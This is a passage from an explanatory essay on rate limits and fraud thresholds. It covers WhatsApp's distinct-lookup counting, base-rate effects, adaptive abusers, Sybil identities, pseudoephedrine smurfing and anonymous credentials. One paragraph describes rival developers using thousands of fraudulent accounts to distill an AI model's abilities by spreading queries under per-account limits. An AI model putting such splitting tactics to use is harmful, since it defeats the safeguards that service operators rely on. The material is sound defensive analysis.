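A worm could evade the virus throttle by contacting new targets slowly, but a lifetime count limits slow activity too. A scraper that looks up one new number a minute would never reach a limit of 100 a minute, but it would reach a lifetime limit of 50,000 in about 35 days. Gegenhuber and colleagues do not give WhatsApp's actual limit, so it is difficult to say how much one account can still collect.

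### Estimating a distinct count without a list

The virus throttle stores five addresses, but an exact lifetime count needs a list of every number a user has ever looked up. If the system discards a number, it cannot check whether a later lookup repeats it.

An estimate needs far less. The example below follows HyperBitT, a method from *Bit-array-based alternatives to HyperLogLog* (Janson, Lumbroso and Sedgewick, 2025). Gegenhuber and colleagues cite that paper in their description of WhatsApp's fix, though WhatsApp may well use a different variant. HyperBitT uses a hash function, a formula that turns each phone number into a random-looking string of 0s and 1s. The same phone number always produces the same string.

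1. Start with 1,024 switches, all of them off.
2. When the user looks up a phone number, compute its string.
3. Use ten digits of the string to choose one of the 1,024 switches.
4. Look at three other digits. If all three are 1, which happens for one phone number in eight, turn the chosen switch on. If it is already on, leave it on.
5. To estimate how many different numbers the user has looked up, count the switches that are still off.

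Looking up the same number again has no effect, because it leads to the same switch and the same three digits. A thousand lookups of one friend's number therefore change at most one switch. Different numbers sometimes lead to the same switch, so multiplying the number of switches that are on by eight still gives too low a count. A logarithm corrects for this.

Each new phone number has a chance of 1 in 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 of turning on any particular switch. After *N* different numbers, the chance that the switch is still off is about *e*^(−*N*/8,192). If *β* (beta) is the share of switches still off, setting the two equal gives:

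*N* ≈ 8,192 × ln(1/*β*)

If half the switches are off, the estimate is 8,192 × ln 2, or about 5,678 different numbers. The switches take up 1,024 bytes, while a plain list of 5,678 phone numbers, at eight bytes each, would take up about 45,000 bytes and permanently record everyone the user had looked up. WhatsApp gives privacy as a reason for using estimates.

The count is approximate. With half of 1,024 switches off, the formula from Janson and colleagues gives a typical error of 4.5 percent, or about 250 numbers in this example. Quadrupling the number of switches would halve the error. A user close to the limit could occasionally hit it a little early, but this hardly matters when the goal is to tell an address book from a list of millions.

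The operator also has to choose the one-in-eight rule in advance. After 50,000 different numbers, only about two of the 1,024 switches would still be off, and the estimate would be unreliable. That is acceptable if the limit is 5,000, because the account would have passed it long before. HyperLogLog, which is older and more widely used, works over a much larger range by storing a small number in place of each switch. This number is the length of the longest run of matching digits so far, and long runs become likely only after many different items.

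### Honest users with many new contacts

A distinct-target count can also penalize people whose honest work involves contacting strangers. A delivery company may message each customer only once, and a recruiter contacts new candidates all day. The count can also penalize new users. On the day somebody joins WhatsApp, every number in their address book is new to the system, even if they have known the people for years.

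The virus throttle deals with this by delaying requests before it refuses any. If the working set has one free place and a user opens a web page that loads material from eight new addresses, the first request goes through at once and the last waits about seven seconds. The delay is annoying, but the page loads, whereas refusing every request over the limit would leave it incomplete.

Such waits seem to have been rare at the time. Twycross and Williamson found that the queue seldom held more than a handful of requests in normal use. When they ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulation of the throttle, most of it passed without delay, and no legitimate traffic was flagged as a worm. They described these results as preliminary, and the data came from one company in the early 2000s. A modern web page may load material from dozens of addresses, so the same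 settings would probably be a nuisance today.

Waiting helps less with a lifetime limit, because a user who has reached it stays there. The operator can set the limit very high, which gives scrapers more room, or set different limits for different users.

WhatsApp feeds its distinct-account estimates into machine-learning models that look for likely scrapers, and applies tighter limits to the accounts they flag. Gegenhuber and colleagues confirmed that the countermeasures worked against large-scale lookups, but they do not report how often WhatsApp restricts honest users by mistake, so we have only WhatsApp's word that normal use is unaffected.

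Messaging 100,000 different users would be a good reason to investigate a personal account, but it can count in a business's favour. Under the rules in Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform*, a business phone number qualifies to send 1,000 messages a second only if it has messaged at least that many different users and meets other conditions.

Meta can treat the two differently only if it knows which accounts belong to businesses. The business label in the app is weak evidence because, as Gegenhuber and colleagues point out, anyone can get it by signing up through the WhatsApp Business app, without formal verification. About 9 percent of the accounts they found had the label, and in several African countries the share was around a third. If the label alone brought a higher lookup limit, scrapers would sign up for it too.

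The share of lookups that fail might better separate a recruiter from a scraper. Only about one in 18 of the 63 billion numbers the researchers checked had an account, while most numbers in a recruiter's address book presumably belong to somebody. But a scraper can avoid most of those failures by starting from a list of real numbers. When the researchers checked 488 million phone numbers from a Facebook leak published in 2021, 58 percent had WhatsApp accounts.

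## Where to set the limit

A lower limit catches more abuse but also stops more honest people. The number of honest people stopped for each abuser caught depends on how much the two groups' habits differ and how rare abusers are.

### The count as a statistical test

Suppose honest accounts on a payment app average 2 transfers a day and abusive ones average 20, with transfers made at random moments and independently of each other. The daily counts then follow a Poisson distribution, so an account that averages *λ* (lambda) transfers a day makes exactly *n* in a day with probability *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*n* / *n*!.

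Dividing the probability for an abusive account by the probability for an honest one gives the likelihood ratio:

(*e*^(−20) × 20^*n*) / (*e*^(−2) × 2^*n*) = *e*^(−18) × 10^*n*

Each extra transfer multiplies the ratio by ten, from 0.15 at seven transfers to 1.5 at eight and 15 at nine. Since a higher count is always stronger evidence of abuse, a rule that flags an account with nine transfers should also flag one with twelve. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no rule using only the count can catch more abusers than a simple threshold without also flagging more honest accounts.

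A single threshold works only if the ratio of abusive to honest accounts keeps rising with the number of payments. Some honest accounts may belong to firms that pay 200 employees on the same day. If abusers average 20 payments, an account that makes 200 is more likely to be running payroll. A single threshold would flag all of these firms, so they need their own limit.

### Rare abusers and false flags

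If the app flags any account with more than 8 transfers in a day, it will flag about 0.024 percent of honest accounts and 99.8 percent of abusive ones. With 100 abusers among a million accounts, that means about 237 false flags and 100 true ones, so only about 30 percent of the flags are right.

The calculation is easiest with odds. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) multiplies the likelihood ratio of an observation by the ratio of bad traffic to good. Here an abusive account is about 4,200 times as likely as an honest one to be over the limit, but there are 9,999 honest accounts for every abusive one. The odds that a flag is right are therefore 4,200 to 9,999, a probability of about 30 percent.

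If the operator closes the abusive accounts after the first day, the honest ones will still produce about 237 flags the next day, and almost none of them will point to an abuser. Over 30 days that adds up to about 7,100 false flags.

The table shows what happens at other limits.

| Flag accounts above | Honest accounts flagged per day | Abusers flagged, out of 100 | Share of flags that are right |
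|---|---|---|---|
| 6 transfers | 4,533 | 100.0 | 2% |
| 8 transfers | 237 | 99.8 | 30% |
| 10 transfers | 8 | 98.9 | 92% |
| 12 transfers | 0.2 | 96.1 | Over 99% |

In this model a limit of 10 is better than 8, because it removes nearly all the false flags and misses only about one more abuser. But real customers vary more. Suppose one honest account in a thousand is a small business that averages 10 transfers a day. A limit of 10 would flag about 42 percent of these businesses on a typical day, and the share of flags that are correct would drop from 92 percent to 19 percent. Operators therefore need data on how much their honest customers vary. Artificial data may not be good enough. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) warns that thresholds tuned on such data will be off if the data doesn't reproduce how often fraudsters trigger each velocity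 rule.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each of which affects ten records. If the software flags all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting the alarms well before half of them were false.

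A fixed limit also does not adjust when the share of malicious traffic changes. Herley and Schechter give the example of a failed login with one of the 100 most common passwords, which might account for 95 percent of malicious requests and 0.5 percent of honest ones. If half of all traffic is malicious, such a failure is almost certainly an attack. If 1 percent is malicious, the probability falls to about 66 percent, and at one request in 10,000 it falls below 2 percent. They consider swings in the malicious share from 50 percent to 1 percent realistic.

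Operators can't look up how much of their traffic is malicious, because nobody can tell from a single login whether it was an attack. Herley and Schechter get around this by assuming that attackers' logins rarely succeed and that honest behaviour changes slowly. They look for the part of the traffic with the fewest attacks, use it to estimate what honest traffic looks like, and compare the rest with that estimate.

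### Weighing the two mistakes

The acceptable number of false flags depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) derive a threshold from these costs for a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. Let *v* be the price of an order and *s* the probability that it is fraudulent. The shop earns a margin *m* on an honest sale and loses a share *d* of the price on a fraudulent one. An investigation costs *c*, and annoying an honest customer costs a further *f*.

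Passing the order brings an expected profit of *vm*(1 − *s*) − *vds*. Investigating it brings −*c* − *f*(1 − *s*), since the model counts no profit on an investigated order even when the customer is honest. The shop should therefore pass the order if

*s* < (*vm* + *c* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

Suppose a shop makes a 10 percent margin on a good order and loses 90 percent of the order's value on a fraudulent one. An investigation costs $5, and annoying a customer costs $20. The shop should then investigate a $500 order if the risk of fraud is above 14 percent, and a $50 order only if it is above 43 percent. If 30 percent of flags are right, the shop should investigate a flagged $500 order but not a flagged $50 one.

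The formula leaves out the number of people available to investigate. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if no analyst has reviewed it by then. Under one fixed rule, 52 percent of alerts expired unreviewed. Scheduling the same staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut this to 2 percent. With a full team, a fixed threshold that blocked the riskiest payments did better than a rule that accounted for the queue, but halving the team removed that advantage.

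When setting a limit, many operators start from the number of alerts they can handle. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes RIFF, a method that picks the rules that catch the most fraud within a ceiling on false positives or alerts. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* measures a system by how many of the *k* alerts investigators can check in a day turn out to be fraud.

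An operator can also set two limits on the same count. In the example, the app could send accounts with more than 8 transfers to a reviewer and block only those with more than 12. In line with this, the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* advises that rules which block payments automatically should raise very few false alarms, since further checks can follow.

Waiting for a second flag also reduces false alarms. If honest accounts were all alike, fewer than one in a million would exceed 8 transfers on two given days, while nearly all the abusers would. But waiting allows another day of abuse, and a busy small business will probably exceed the limit on the second day too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses similar waiting policies, on the grounds that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare.

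### When the abuser learns the limit

All these calculations assume that abusers keep making 20 transfers a day. If they learn that the limit is 8, they can slow down to 8, and detection will fall from 99.8 percent to zero. But if the transfers stay the same size, each abuser will take 60 percent less money a day.

Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters look for holes in a system by "poking" at it, then cluster just below the line. FraudFox gives more weight to orders near the line when it learns from new cases, so the line moves in response.

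The usual measures of a test don't help in choosing a limit when abusers adapt like this. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it, so the detection rate is zero at any threshold. They propose comparing limits by how much damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time and by the expected time between false alarms.

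Under a spending cap, the loss bound gives the most damage an abuser can do. For an abuser with several accounts, it becomes:

loss bound = identities × cap per period × periods until discovery

An abuser who controls 50 accounts, each capped at £500 a day, and is discovered after four days can take at most 50 × £500 × 4 = £100,000. If the cap resets at midnight, the maximum is £125,000, because 96 hours can span five calendar days.

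Halving any of the three factors halves the loss. Operators choose the cap, but they can only estimate how many identities one person can obtain. They also need another way to discover abuse, such as customer complaints or audits, because an abuser who stays under the limit never triggers it. At £500 a day, an abuser with one account could take nearly half a million pounds in almost 32 months, the average time that insider fraud in the Secret Service files went unnoticed.

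Recovering the money afterwards may not reduce the loss much either. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, Brazil's recovery scheme for Pix returned only 9 percent of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025, mostly because the receiving accounts no longer held enough to repay the victims.

Adding up small excesses can tighten the bound. Urbina and colleagues let an attacker falsify a water-level sensor's readings in a test plant to try to make a tank overflow. When the alarm checked each reading separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unnoticed, unless the threshold was so tight that it caused many false alarms. An alarm that kept a running sum of the deviations prevented the spill, with a false alarm only about every 170 minutes.

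The same method works for transfers. Each day the app adds the number of transfers minus five to a running total, which never goes below zero, and flags the account when the total exceeds 10. This is a leaky bucket that raises an alarm when it overflows. An abuser who makes 8 transfers a day adds three to the total daily and is flagged on the fourth day. To avoid a flag for 30 days, the abuser can make at most 10 + 5 × 30 = 160 transfers, compared with 240 under the daily limit of 8. Honest accounts that average 2 transfers a day would almost never reach the threshold.

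### Honest people over the limit

If the only goal were to limit losses, the cap should be very low, since a cap of zero allows no loss. But a low cap also does harm, mainly to honest people in unusual circumstances.

Some of them are busy, like the small businesses above, and others have an emergency. Somebody who has to pay a £3,000 hospital deposit tonight would need six days to pay it under a cap of £500 a day. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that wrongly blocking a payment does harm equal to R$50 plus 2 percent of the amount. For R$1,975, the average accepted fraud claim, that comes to about R$90, so stopping one fraud would justify wrongly blocking about 22 payments of the same size. But this formula would badly understate the harm to a person who cannot pay a hospital.

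People who share an account add to each other's counts. If five employees use one login and each averages 2 transfers a day, the account averages 10 and goes over a limit of 8 on two days out of three.

Sharing an internet address has the same effect, and people often don't know they are sharing one. IPv4 addresses, the older kind, have run short, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. Giotsas and Fayed found in *One IP address, many users* that websites on Cloudflare's network rate-limited these shared addresses three times as often as others, even though Cloudflare's software attributed a smaller share of their requests to bots (on average 7 percent, against 13.1 percent for other addresses). The likely cause is volume, since shared addresses generate proportionally 16 times as many requests, according to slides from Cloudflare (2025).

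Limits per IP address burden users in Africa and parts of Asia more, because these regions have few addresses for their number of users and rely more on sharing them. Websites can reduce the harm by counting requests per account once a user has logged in. Before that, they can allow more requests from addresses they know many people share, although this also lets a scraper behind one of those addresses make more requests.

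Some limits are stricter than they need to be because nobody has checked them. Many systems lock an account after three wrong passwords. *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (Brostoff and Sasse, 2003) examined real login attempts at a large university. According to Herley and Schechter's summary, allowing ten attempts would have let through hardly any more attacks and prevented many unnecessary lockouts. A simulation study, *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout*, also concluded that three may well be too strict. A few extra attempts help a person who has mixed up several passwords far more than they help an attacker who needs thousands of guesses.

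### One limit for everyone, or one for each customer

A single limit is easy to explain and caps losses at the same level on every account. But it has to be high enough for busy customers, so it is far higher than everyone else needs. If the limit is 8 transfers a day, a thief who steals the login of someone who makes one a week can still make all 8.

Limits based on each customer's history can suit both quiet customers and businesses. Suppose a quiet customer averages 0.2 transfers a day and a business averages 10. With daily limits of 3 and 22, the app would wrongly flag the quiet customer on about 0.006 percent of days and the business on about 0.03 percent. The thief can now make only 3 transfers a day with the quiet customer's login, instead of 8, but can make 22 with the business's login. The maximum loss therefore depends on which accounts thieves steal.

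Much recent fraud detection compares customers with their own past. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), which concerns payments by AI agents, uses the size of a payment relative to earlier spending, the time since the last one, the hour of the day and the customer's history with the merchant. It calculates these only from earlier transactions, so that tests don't include information that would be unavailable when the system has to decide.

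A new customer has no past activity to compare with, but low starting limits that rise with the account's age make a new account less useful to an abuser. The age of the recipient's account can help too. Before a Pix transfer, the paying bank can see how old the receiving account is, how many payments it has settled in the past 90 days and 12 months, and whether other institutions have marked it for fraud.

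All these methods are weak against an abuser who builds up a history first. Axelsson noted that an attacker may train a self-learning system to treat abuse as normal. Suppose the app sets each month's daily limit at twice the account's daily average for the previous month. An abuser who starts at 2 transfers a day and always uses the full allowance gets 4 a day in the first month, 8 in the second and 128 in the sixth. A fixed ceiling on the personal limit stops this growth, and slower increases make the abuser wait longer.

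Stealing an account with a good history is quicker than building one. Herley and Schechter note that spam from email accounts with good reputations succeeds far more often than spam from new ones, so those accounts are attractive targets. *SR-Fraud* (2026) gives a language model up to 15 of a customer's recent transactions and a summary of their pace, and instructs it to treat them as context, not as automatic evidence that the customer is legitimate.

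### Secret and published limits

If abusers adapt to a limit once they know it, an obvious response is to keep it secret. Herley and Schechter found that no large web service appeared to disclose how it handles password guessing.

A determined abuser can probably discover a secret limit quickly. If the system refuses the ninth transfer, anyone can find the limit by making transfers until one fails. A silent flag reveals less, but the abuser can run test accounts at different speeds and see which ones the operator closes. If the limit could be anything from 1 to 128, the abuser can find it in seven tests by halving the range each time. Honest customers are unlikely to run such tests, so a secret limit can still surprise them after abusers have found it.

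Operators can instead keep changing the limit. If the app picks a limit between 5 and 12 at random each day, an abuser who makes 8 transfers a day will exceed it on average three days out of eight, and has about a 15 percent chance of staying within it for four days in a row. To be safe, the abuser has to slow down to 5. But because the limit is sometimes very low, the app would wrongly flag about 2,800 honest accounts a day, compared with 237 under the fixed limit of 8. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes research that treats this choice as a game between defender and attacker. In one version, the defender tries to minimize the combined losses from false alarms, attacks and switching between thresholds.

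A spending cap needs less secrecy, because it restricts even an abuser who knows the exact figure. Publishing it lets honest customers plan, for instance by spreading a large payment over several days or asking for a higher limit in advance. In Brazil, a public rule caps Pix transfers from individual accounts at R$1,000 between 8 pm and 6 am, unless the customer has raised the limit. Thieves can read the rule too, but it still restricts what they can take from a stolen account overnight. The bank can keep secret the thresholds that send a transfer to a reviewer, since those lose most of their usefulness once abusers know them.

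## Splitting activity across many identities

Every limit that counts activity has a counting key, such as an account, a card or a person. If the limit is *L* per key, an actor with *n* keys has a total allowance of *nL*. With 34 recipients, the dishonest worker at the refund desk could have made all 400 refunds without taking any recipient over the $500 daily cap.

Splitting means dividing activity into pieces, or among identities, so that each piece or identity stays under the limit. Bank regulators call it structuring, and drug investigators call it smurfing.

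The shop can defeat this version by adding a separate counter for each worker, which would reach 400 no matter who received the money. That works because the shop hired its workers and knows how many it has. A website usually knows its users only by email addresses, phone numbers and cards, and anyone can get more of those.

### The price of one more identity

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether a computer network can tell how many separate participants it has when it can only see their messages. In a "Sybil attack", one participant poses as many. The network could try to detect this by sending every claimed participant a hard puzzle at the same moment, since one computer should not be able to solve two in time.

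But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so a machine with 100 times as much power can pass as 100 participants. If the network tests newcomers at different times, even a weak machine can pass as any number of them, because it finishes one puzzle before it starts the next. Similarly, if the network accepts any newcomer that ten participants vouch for, ten dishonest participants can get as many invented ones accepted as they like. And if 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, one weak machine can show a different name to each group of ten and get 100 names accepted.

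Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Even an authority must ensure that each person gets only one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing so. In practice somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive.

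Most operators would settle for making false identities too expensive to be worth having. Splitting pays as long as the gain under one more cap exceeds the cost of one more identity. Suppose each permitted action earns the abuser *g*, the limit is *L* actions per period, the identity lasts *T* periods, and it costs *k* to obtain. One more identity is worth buying if

*g* × *L* × *T* > *k*

If the extra actions a second identity allows earn more than the identity costs, the same is true of the hundredth, until identities become more expensive or the extra actions earn less. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* applies a similar comparison to whole attacks. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of its goal, divided by the cost of an identity, exceeds a critical value that depends on the application.

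*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) observes that when each extra identity brings proportionally more benefit, everyone has a reason to acquire a few, even if many people can get only one or two. A thousand people with three accounts each are harder to find than one person with 3,000.

The *T* in the formula favours the abuser. An account that costs $5 to create and earns $1 a day pays for itself in five days, then makes a profit each time the limit resets. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) therefore argues for imposing a cost on every identity in every period. At $1.10 a day, the same account would lose money every day.

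Operators can also misjudge *k*. Many websites ask for a phone number on the assumption that each new account will need a new one, but one number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out what this sharing saves. If a number costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, and each account has a further cost *c* that cannot be shared, then *g* accounts (here *g* is the number of accounts) cost

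*K* × ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *g* × *c*

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a number costs $2 and verifies five accounts, which cost another 10 cents each. A hundred accounts then cost $50, although an operator who assumed one number per account would have estimated $210. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates were between 1.6 and 4.3 times too high.

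Raising the price of phone numbers would be a poor remedy. If the price doubled to $4, an honest user with one account would pay $2 more, while the abuser would pay only 40 cents more per account. Allowing only one account per number costs the honest user nothing extra and raises the abuser's bill to $210. But it prevents the second member of a couple who share a phone from opening an account.

### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

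American pharmacies provide the best natural experiment on splitting. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines, is also the main ingredient of illegally made methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Buyers must show identification, and shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and log every sale. Purchases are therefore counted against an official identity, which is much harder to multiply than an email address.

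Thirty-five states passed similar laws of their own between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, used the different starting dates to estimate what the laws did. Their basic model is

labs found = *β* × law + state effect + month effect + error

for each state in each month, where "law" is 0 before a state's rules began and 1 afterwards. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between, say, Missouri and Vermont, and the month effect absorbs changes that hit the whole country at once. What remains in *β* (beta) is the change in states that had just adopted the rules, compared with states that had not.

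The laws cut the number of labs found by about five a month from an average of 13.9, or 36 percent, after allowing for each state's own trend. The true fall may have been larger, because some police forces used the new sales logs to find labs. The states that adopted the laws showed no sign of a separate downward trend in the year before, which makes the estimate more credible.

Methamphetamine users seem to have been barely affected. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter, but found no significant change in the drug's price, positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or drug arrests. Supplies from elsewhere, probably Mexico in particular, appear to have filled the gap. Fewer labs still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste.

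It is hard to say how much of the 36 percent came from the limit itself. States usually adopted the limit together with identification, logbooks or counter sales, and Dobkin and colleagues date each law from whichever part came first. Counter sales deter theft, which a purchase limit doesn't affect. Without identification, a clerk can restrict only what a customer buys in one visit, because the store can't link that customer's purchases over a month.

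McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2008), in *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends...*, compared 32 states from 2004 to 2006 to try to separate the effect of quantity limits from that of other sales rules. After adjusting for other differences, they found fewer lab seizures in states that only limited quantities than in states with neither limits nor rules for clerks. Seven states with no such laws of their own offer a cleaner test, because the federal quantity limit took effect in April 2006 and the identification and counter rules followed in September. Seizures in those states fell significantly after the first change but not after the second.

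That is only mild evidence for the limit, because those seven states had few labs to begin with and the data end about three months after the second change. In Arkansas and California, which had older laws, seizures fell after both changes. The group's later paper, *State Methamphetamine Precursor Policies and Changes in Small Toxic Lab Methamphetamine Production* (2011), found the largest falls in states that combined quantity limits, checks by clerks and an agency to monitor compliance. Making violations a crime had no detectable effect.

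Dobkin and colleagues' lab data stop in March 2008, so they miss most of the later rise. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers a longer period. It counts lab incidents, which include dump sites and seized equipment as well as working labs. These fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials blamed the rise on a new way of making the drug in a single plastic bottle, which needed less pseudoephedrine, and on smurfing, in which groups of people each bought the legal amount and pooled it.

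Resale profits explain why rings recruit extra buyers. According to GAO, a box of pseudoephedrine that cost $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100. The average box in the sales records held just under 2 grams, so one person could legally buy four a month and make a profit of at least $92. Each additional identity is worth that much under this limit, and a recruit might accept a small share of it. GAO lists elderly people, homeless people and college students among those recruited. A Phoenix detective told KPBS, in *Criminal Rings Find Loopholes In Pseudoephedrine Limits*, about a ring of 100 buyers who visited between five and 15 shops a day.

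At first, buyers could also exceed the limit under one name, because shops did not share their records. Several states fixed this with electronic tracking, which checks each purchase against sales at other shops and alerts the clerk to refuse the sale if the customer is over the limit. In 2011, the main system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, or 2.7 percent of attempts, though some were blocked for other reasons, such as the buyer's age. Yet lab incidents rose steeply in the three states that had used tracking longest.

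| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents might have risen even faster without tracking, so these figures do not prove that it was useless. The bottle method and Mexico's restrictions on pseudoephedrine imports in 2008 and 2009 would both have pushed incidents up anyway. *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription...* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) attributes a rebound in American production to the Mexican restrictions. *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* (2017), a study of pharmacy tracking in Queensland, found a fall in production incidents too small to distinguish from chance. Tracking enforced the limit on each name, but the evidence that this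 reduced production is weak.

The limit on each name mattered little to one ring in Tennessee. At least eight people used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the tracking system blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams. Eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time, so the false names added little to what eight people could buy legally. The main use of the false names may have been to keep the real ones out of the records. GAO reports that false identities had corrupted the sales databases so much that prosecutors preferred eyewitnesses.

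Blocking purchases also had an unexpected drawback, because a hard limit can prevent police from collecting evidence that a soft limit would provide. Police in Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that let people exceed the limit and reported them afterwards. An illegal purchase gave officers grounds for a search warrant. Once the new system refused such purchases, the buyers stayed within the law and were harder to identify.

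Oregon and Mississippi stopped counting purchases and required a prescription, which makes a doctor judge why the customer wants the medicine. Neither state limited how much a doctor could prescribe. Cunningham and colleagues compared Mississippi with a combination of other places weighted to match its record before the law. In the two years after the law took effect, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, against 3,403 in the comparison, or 77 percent fewer. The researchers found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

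The estimate is larger than the 36 percent for the earlier laws, but the two come from different periods and methods, and the second counts only small labs. The restrictions also burdened honest buyers. Recorded sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and some of the people who stopped buying it there surely needed it for colds. Others bought it in neighbouring states, which recorded more than 172,000 purchases with Mississippi identity documents.

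### Passwords, tickets and copied AI models

An extra identity online often costs less than a recruit to buy from a pharmacy, and sometimes it costs nothing. A website that locks an account after ten wrong passwords stops someone who tries thousands of passwords on one account. But an attacker can try one common password on each of a million accounts. If one person in 500 uses that password, the attacker gets into 2,000 accounts, and no account records more than one wrong guess. The attacker doesn't have to buy any identities, because the website counts wrong guesses per account and the accounts belong to the victims.

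Counting guesses per internet address helps until an attacker spreads a million guesses over 10,000 hijacked computers, so that each makes only 100. It works better to count how often the same wrong password is tried across the whole site, because using more accounts or addresses doesn't lower that count. The site can then ask for a second login check whenever somebody tries a frequently guessed password, without locking anyone out. It should not keep a readable list of wrong guesses, though, because many of them are real passwords with typos.

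Concert tickets are closer to the pharmacy case. If a seller allows four tickets per customer, a broker with 100 accounts can buy 400. At a resale profit of $50 a ticket, each account is worth $200 per concert. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster, alleging that they knowingly let brokers use multiple accounts to exceed ticket limits. Live Nation disputes the allegations. Whatever the court decides, earning fees on both the first sale and the resale gives a company less reason to look for linked accounts.

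Pharmacies had a similar conflict of interest. CVS paid $75 million to settle a federal case over a loophole in its tracking that let customers buy pseudoephedrine several times a day. After CVS fixed it, sales of the drug at 11 shops in Los Angeles fell by 88 percent, according to KPBS. Some of those buyers may have gone to other shops, but the loophole had clearly increased CVS's sales.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that rival developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models. The method, called distillation, is to collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. Per-account limits do little to stop this. For example, a copier who needed 10 million answers and had 20,000 accounts would have to ask only 500 questions from each, as many as a programmer might ask in an ordinary week.

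### Linking accounts and checking identities

A service provider can spot a farm of 20,000 accounts only by looking at the accounts together. Many of them may use the same payment card, run on the same device or ask similar questions at the same times. The provider can group accounts that share such features and apply one limit to each group. Whoever runs the farm then gets one allowance per group and has to buy separate cards and devices to get more.

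Families, flatmates and colleagues also share devices and payment cards. Linking accounts by device would treat everyone who uses the same public library computer as one person. Links can also chain. If Ana shares a card with Ben, and Ben once logged in on Carla's laptop, a simple program puts all three in one group, and Carla may lose her account because of something Ana did. An operator can reduce such mistakes by requiring two matching features before it links accounts, or by giving larger groups a larger allowance. Both changes also let a careful abuser do more before reaching a limit.

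The response should be milder when the link between accounts is weak. If three accounts share a postal address, a shared ticket limit might annoy a family, but closing all three would be much worse. An appeal helps only if the operator tells people which link caused the problem, though doing so also shows abusers what to avoid.

A verified identity is a stronger key. The operator might ask for a passport or a video of the user's face, and allow one account per person. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes measuring such checks by the cost of forging an identity that passes them, which gives the operator a figure for *k* in the earlier formula. If a false identity that passes the check sells for $30, the check can protect an allowance worth $10 but not one worth $300.

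Even a perfect document check cannot show whether somebody is acting for themselves. The recruits who bought cold medicine included real people with real documents, and a broker or a model copier can hire such people too. Verification then raises the price of an identity to whatever a person charges to lend theirs. It also shuts out people without suitable documents and requires every website that uses it to keep copies of passports secure. These burdens may be reasonable for a $1,000 transfer, but they are excessive for reading a news article.

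### Anonymous credentials with a fixed number of uses

An anonymous rate-limited credential is a cryptographic way to limit each person's activity without tracking it. One organisation, the issuer, checks who is entitled to a credential. The credential works like a book of numbered tickets that all look different to the person who collects them. A website can then enforce the limit without learning which user is making a request or whether two requests come from the same user.

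Suppose the limit is *N* = 100 requests a day at one website. One common design works as follows:

1. The user's software picks a secret number *s* and sends the issuer a sealed version, which hides *s* but prevents the software from changing it later.
2. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a credential, for instance because they have a paid account, and signs the sealed number without seeing it.
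3. For each request, the software picks a number *i* from 1 to 100 that it has not yet used that day. It computes a tag, *D*^(1/(*s* + *i*)), where *D* is a public value derived from the website's name and the date. (The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from the tag to *s*.)
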